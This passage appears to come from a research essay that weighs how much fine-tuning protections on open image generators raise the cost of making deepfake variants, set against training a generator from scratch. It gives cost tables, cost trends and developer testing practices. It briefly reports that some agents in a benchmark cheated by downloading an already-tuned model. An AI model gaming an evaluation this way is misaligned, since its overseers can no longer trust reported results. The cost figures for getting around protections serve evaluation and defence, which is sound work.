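They take this as evidence that filtering reduces misuse, while allowing that changes in architecture or users' preferences may have contributed. Version 2 has about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but it also has about 80 times fewer variants of every other kind, so most of the difference comes from people avoiding version 2. Forum posts quoted by Kamachee and colleagues suggest that some people avoided it because of the filter. The filter kept version 2 from becoming a tool for this use, but we can't tell from the counts whether it reduced the total, because version 1 was still available.

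Adapted copies are just as hard to withdraw. In May 2025, the sharing site banned variants made to depict real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then organized to re-upload more than 5,000 of them to another platform, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite removal requests.

Most of these variants are LoRA adapters. The sharing site reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters there in 2024. An adapter generally works only with the model it was trained for or a closely related one, so a large stock of adapters for an old generator gives people a reason to keep using that generator after a better, protected one comes out.

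### The gap in scale

If no other model will do, the adversary must either fine-tune the protected model or train one from scratch, and the gap between these options depends greatly on the kind of model. Training a small classifier from scratch takes seven minutes with the standard recipe in *cifar10-airbench*, while Hawkins and colleagues estimate that a typical LoRA job takes about 15 minutes. Among larger adaptation jobs, 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 7.3 GPU hours in *Draw and Tell* (2026). *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) estimates 14 to 21 hours for a LoRA-type adapter on FLUX.1.

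The compute and money needed to train a generator from scratch vary widely. *Z-Image* (2025) reports 314,000 GPU hours and a total cost of under $630,000. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) reports 192,000 hours on older processors, and *Know, then Draw* (2026) gives a budget of about 6,600 hours. *Asuka-FM* (Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues, 2026) describes a small text-to-image model trained on a single consumer graphics card for $53. *MiniDog* (2026), a teaching codebase, pre-trains a generator of dog pictures in about an hour on four older cards.

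| Job | Training pictures | GPU hours | Multiple of a 15-minute LoRA job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier from scratch | 50,000 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Typical LoRA job | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Dog generator from scratch | – | 4 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | 7.3 | 29 |
| Adapter for FLUX.1 | – | 14–21 | 56–84 |
| Asuka-FM from scratch | 625,000 | 161 | 645 |
| Know, then Draw from scratch | – | 6,600 | 26,400 |
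| Lens from scratch | 800 million | 192,000 | 768,000 |
| Z-Image from scratch | – | 314,000 | 1,256,000 |

The multiples are rough because the processors differ. The data-center processors used for Z-Image do far more arithmetic per hour than a consumer card, so the last row understates the gap. Training Z-Image took 15,000 to 22,000 times as many GPU hours as even the slower FLUX.1 adapter.

If adapting a protected model takes as much compute as training from scratch, the protection therefore slows adaptation by a factor of more than 10,000 for a full-size generator, but perhaps only 17 for a classifier, based on Kornblith and colleagues' average. Even if adapting a protected generator took only a hundredth of the compute needed to train one from scratch, a 15-minute job would still become one of more than 3,000 GPU hours.

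Training from scratch can take less time when the task is narrow. The dog generator, for example, takes only about four times as long to pre-train as to fine-tune. An adversary who needs only one kind of picture, such as a face against a plain background, might not have to train a general-purpose generator.

### What "from scratch" leaves out

People who train a generator from scratch usually still reuse earlier work. Rodrigo González and colleagues started with random weights in the part of the network that removes noise, but they took the autoencoder, which compresses and restores pictures, from FLUX.2 and used a released language model to encode prompts. Their captions came from another project, and three of their five sources of training data consist of pictures made by other generators. The $53 covers none of this earlier work. Training without any pre-trained model, as the strict definition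 requires, would cost more, but an adversary has no reason to follow that definition.

The largest training runs also reuse existing models. *Lens* uses the same autoencoder and a released language model with 20 billion weights. GPT-4.1 wrote captions averaging 109 words for the 800 million training pictures, and the 192,000 GPU hours do not include this captioning.

An adversary who starts over to get pictures of one person must pay for general training and then for a LoRA job to adapt the new generator to that person. The general training has to happen only once if whoever pays for it publishes the weights. Z-Image's $630,000 training cost would come to $18 per variant if spread over the almost 35,000 deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

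The cheap generator, Asuka-FM, is also worse. It scores 78.5 on DPG-Bench, which measures how well pictures match long prompts, compared with 83.8 for FLUX.1 and 88.1 for Z-Image. These scores may understate the difference in realism. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with 3 billion weights on public data. It scored 86.7, but they say its pictures remain "noticeably inferior in overall visual quality" to those of leading models. Someone who needs a convincing fake portrait therefore can't assume that $53 is enough. The price of training from scratch depends on the target level, as the result did in SOPHON's tests.

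### A moving baseline

Training from scratch is also getting cheaper. Rodrigo González and colleagues trained an image generator for $53, and they cite an earlier low-budget generator that cost $1,890 and another that cost $535 to $620. The three models differ in size and quality, so these figures don't measure progress precisely, but the downward trend is clear. Among larger models, Lens came out six months after Z-Image and matched or beat it on several benchmarks with about 19% of the training compute.

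Suppose a protected model costs $600 to adapt. If training from scratch costs $1,890, adaptation costs about a third as much, so the protection fails the test. The same protection passes easily against a $53 baseline, because adaptation then costs 11 times as much as training from scratch. But an adversary who would once have paid $600 can now pay $53, if the cheaper generator is good enough for them.

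Adaptation also takes less compute than it used to. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports the GPU hours needed to adapt a generator by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for pictures that match the prompt. An established method needed about 2,000 GPU hours, and a newer one needs about 90 on a faster processor. Even if each newer hour counts as three older ones, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about seven.

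If training from scratch gets cheaper by a factor of $s$ each year, and adapting the protected model by a factor of $a$, then after $t$ years

$$\frac{C_{\text{protected}}(t)}{C_{\text{scratch}}(t)}=\left(\frac{s}{a}\right)^{t}\frac{C_{\text{protected}}(0)}{C_{\text{scratch}}(0)}$$

With $s=5$ and $a=2$, if adapting a protected model costs 40% as much as training from scratch this year, it will cost 100% as much next year. The model will then count as fully protected, even though adapting it will cost half as much as before.

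An evaluator should therefore report the absolute cost, the relative cost and the date. A useful summary might read: "In December 2026, reaching the target took 40 hours on an RTX 4090, or about $13. This was a quarter of the cost of training from scratch and 160 times the cost of adapting the unprotected model." Naming the best unprotected alternative available on that date would also help, because a single new release can suddenly lower the adversary's cost.

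Estimating the absolute cost requires both the type of processor and its hourly price. Lens took 61% as many GPU hours as Z-Image but used slower processors, so most of its saving in compute doesn't show up in that figure. Prices also vary. Z-Image's total works out at about $2 per GPU hour, while Rodrigo González and colleagues list $1.50 for the same processor, which would make the run about $160,000 cheaper. They also list another processor at $2.89 an hour, but their estimate of about $2,016 for 576 hours on it works out at $3.50 an hour.

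### Data, skill and time

An adversary needs data as well as compute. Collecting 20 photographs of someone for fine-tuning takes minutes, while training a general-purpose generator from scratch requires a large set of captioned pictures. This data requirement is also shrinking. Zeng and colleagues cut their training mix from about 88 million distinct pictures to 4.4 million, repeating each one more often, and the score on DPG-Bench fell only from 85.6 to 84.7. All of their pictures came from public datasets.

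Skill is harder to price. Henderson and colleagues say task blocking should increase the talent an adversary needs, as well as the compute and data. Zeng and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments to find a good design, using over 700,000 processor hours. They published the results, and Rodrigo González and colleagues used several of them in their $53 model. The first group to train a good generator cheaply needs a lot of skill, but later groups can copy much of its method.

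AI agents may further reduce the need for skill. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a chosen benchmark, with no human doing the tuning. Some agents cheated by downloading a model that someone else had already tuned. An adversary could do the same, and it is often the cheapest option. The benchmark tests language models, so it doesn't measure how well an agent can find a way to adapt a protected image generator. Stronger agents have come out since it appeared in March 2026. To measure the skill an attack requires, evaluators could record how many hours of expert work theirs took and how far an agent gets without help.

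Training from scratch also takes time. Asuka-FM takes almost a week to train on one card, and Lens took about two months on 128 processors. A week's wait could deter someone acting on impulse, even if they were willing to pay $53.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that such friction reduces harm even when determined people can get around it, partly because many of those who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill. Their evidence is from online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because the piracy study concerns how easily people can find something that already exists. Most people who use a deepfake variant never train anything, so a fine-tuning protection affects them only if it discourages the smaller, most skilled group who make the variants.

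Even so, small costs could add up for someone making many variants. At 15 minutes each, the almost 35,000 variants would have taken about 8,750 GPU hours to train. A suitable card rents for $0.33 an hour, so they would have cost under $3,000 in total, or about 8 cents each. If a protection made training take 100 times as long, each variant would cost about $8 and take 25 hours. That would barely deter a determined person who wanted one variant, but someone making hundreds would need months of GPU time.

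### What developers publish about fine-tuning tests

Developers of open models rarely say whether they have tested any of this. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for their ten families of video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or testing its safety after fine-tuning. The researchers also wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. Only two developers said they had tested for sexual content, one of them only by email. The search covered only reports in English, so it may have missed some tests.

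Developers report mostly on their data. The Lens team describes using a classifier to remove sexual images from its training set, and the report on the most widely adapted family of video models has one sentence about a similar filter. Filtering may force an adversary to teach the model something new, but only a fine-tuning test can show how much work that takes. That video family is popular for sexual content, which suggests that its filter wasn't much of an obstacle.

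The compute required is a poor reason for a large developer to skip such a test. Fifty LoRA jobs of 15 minutes take 12.5 GPU hours, less than a hundredth of a percent of what it took to train Lens. Even fifty 21-hour jobs would take about half a percent. The developer of a full-size generator has also already done the part of the comparison that outside researchers can't afford, because it trained the model from scratch and knows how much compute that took.
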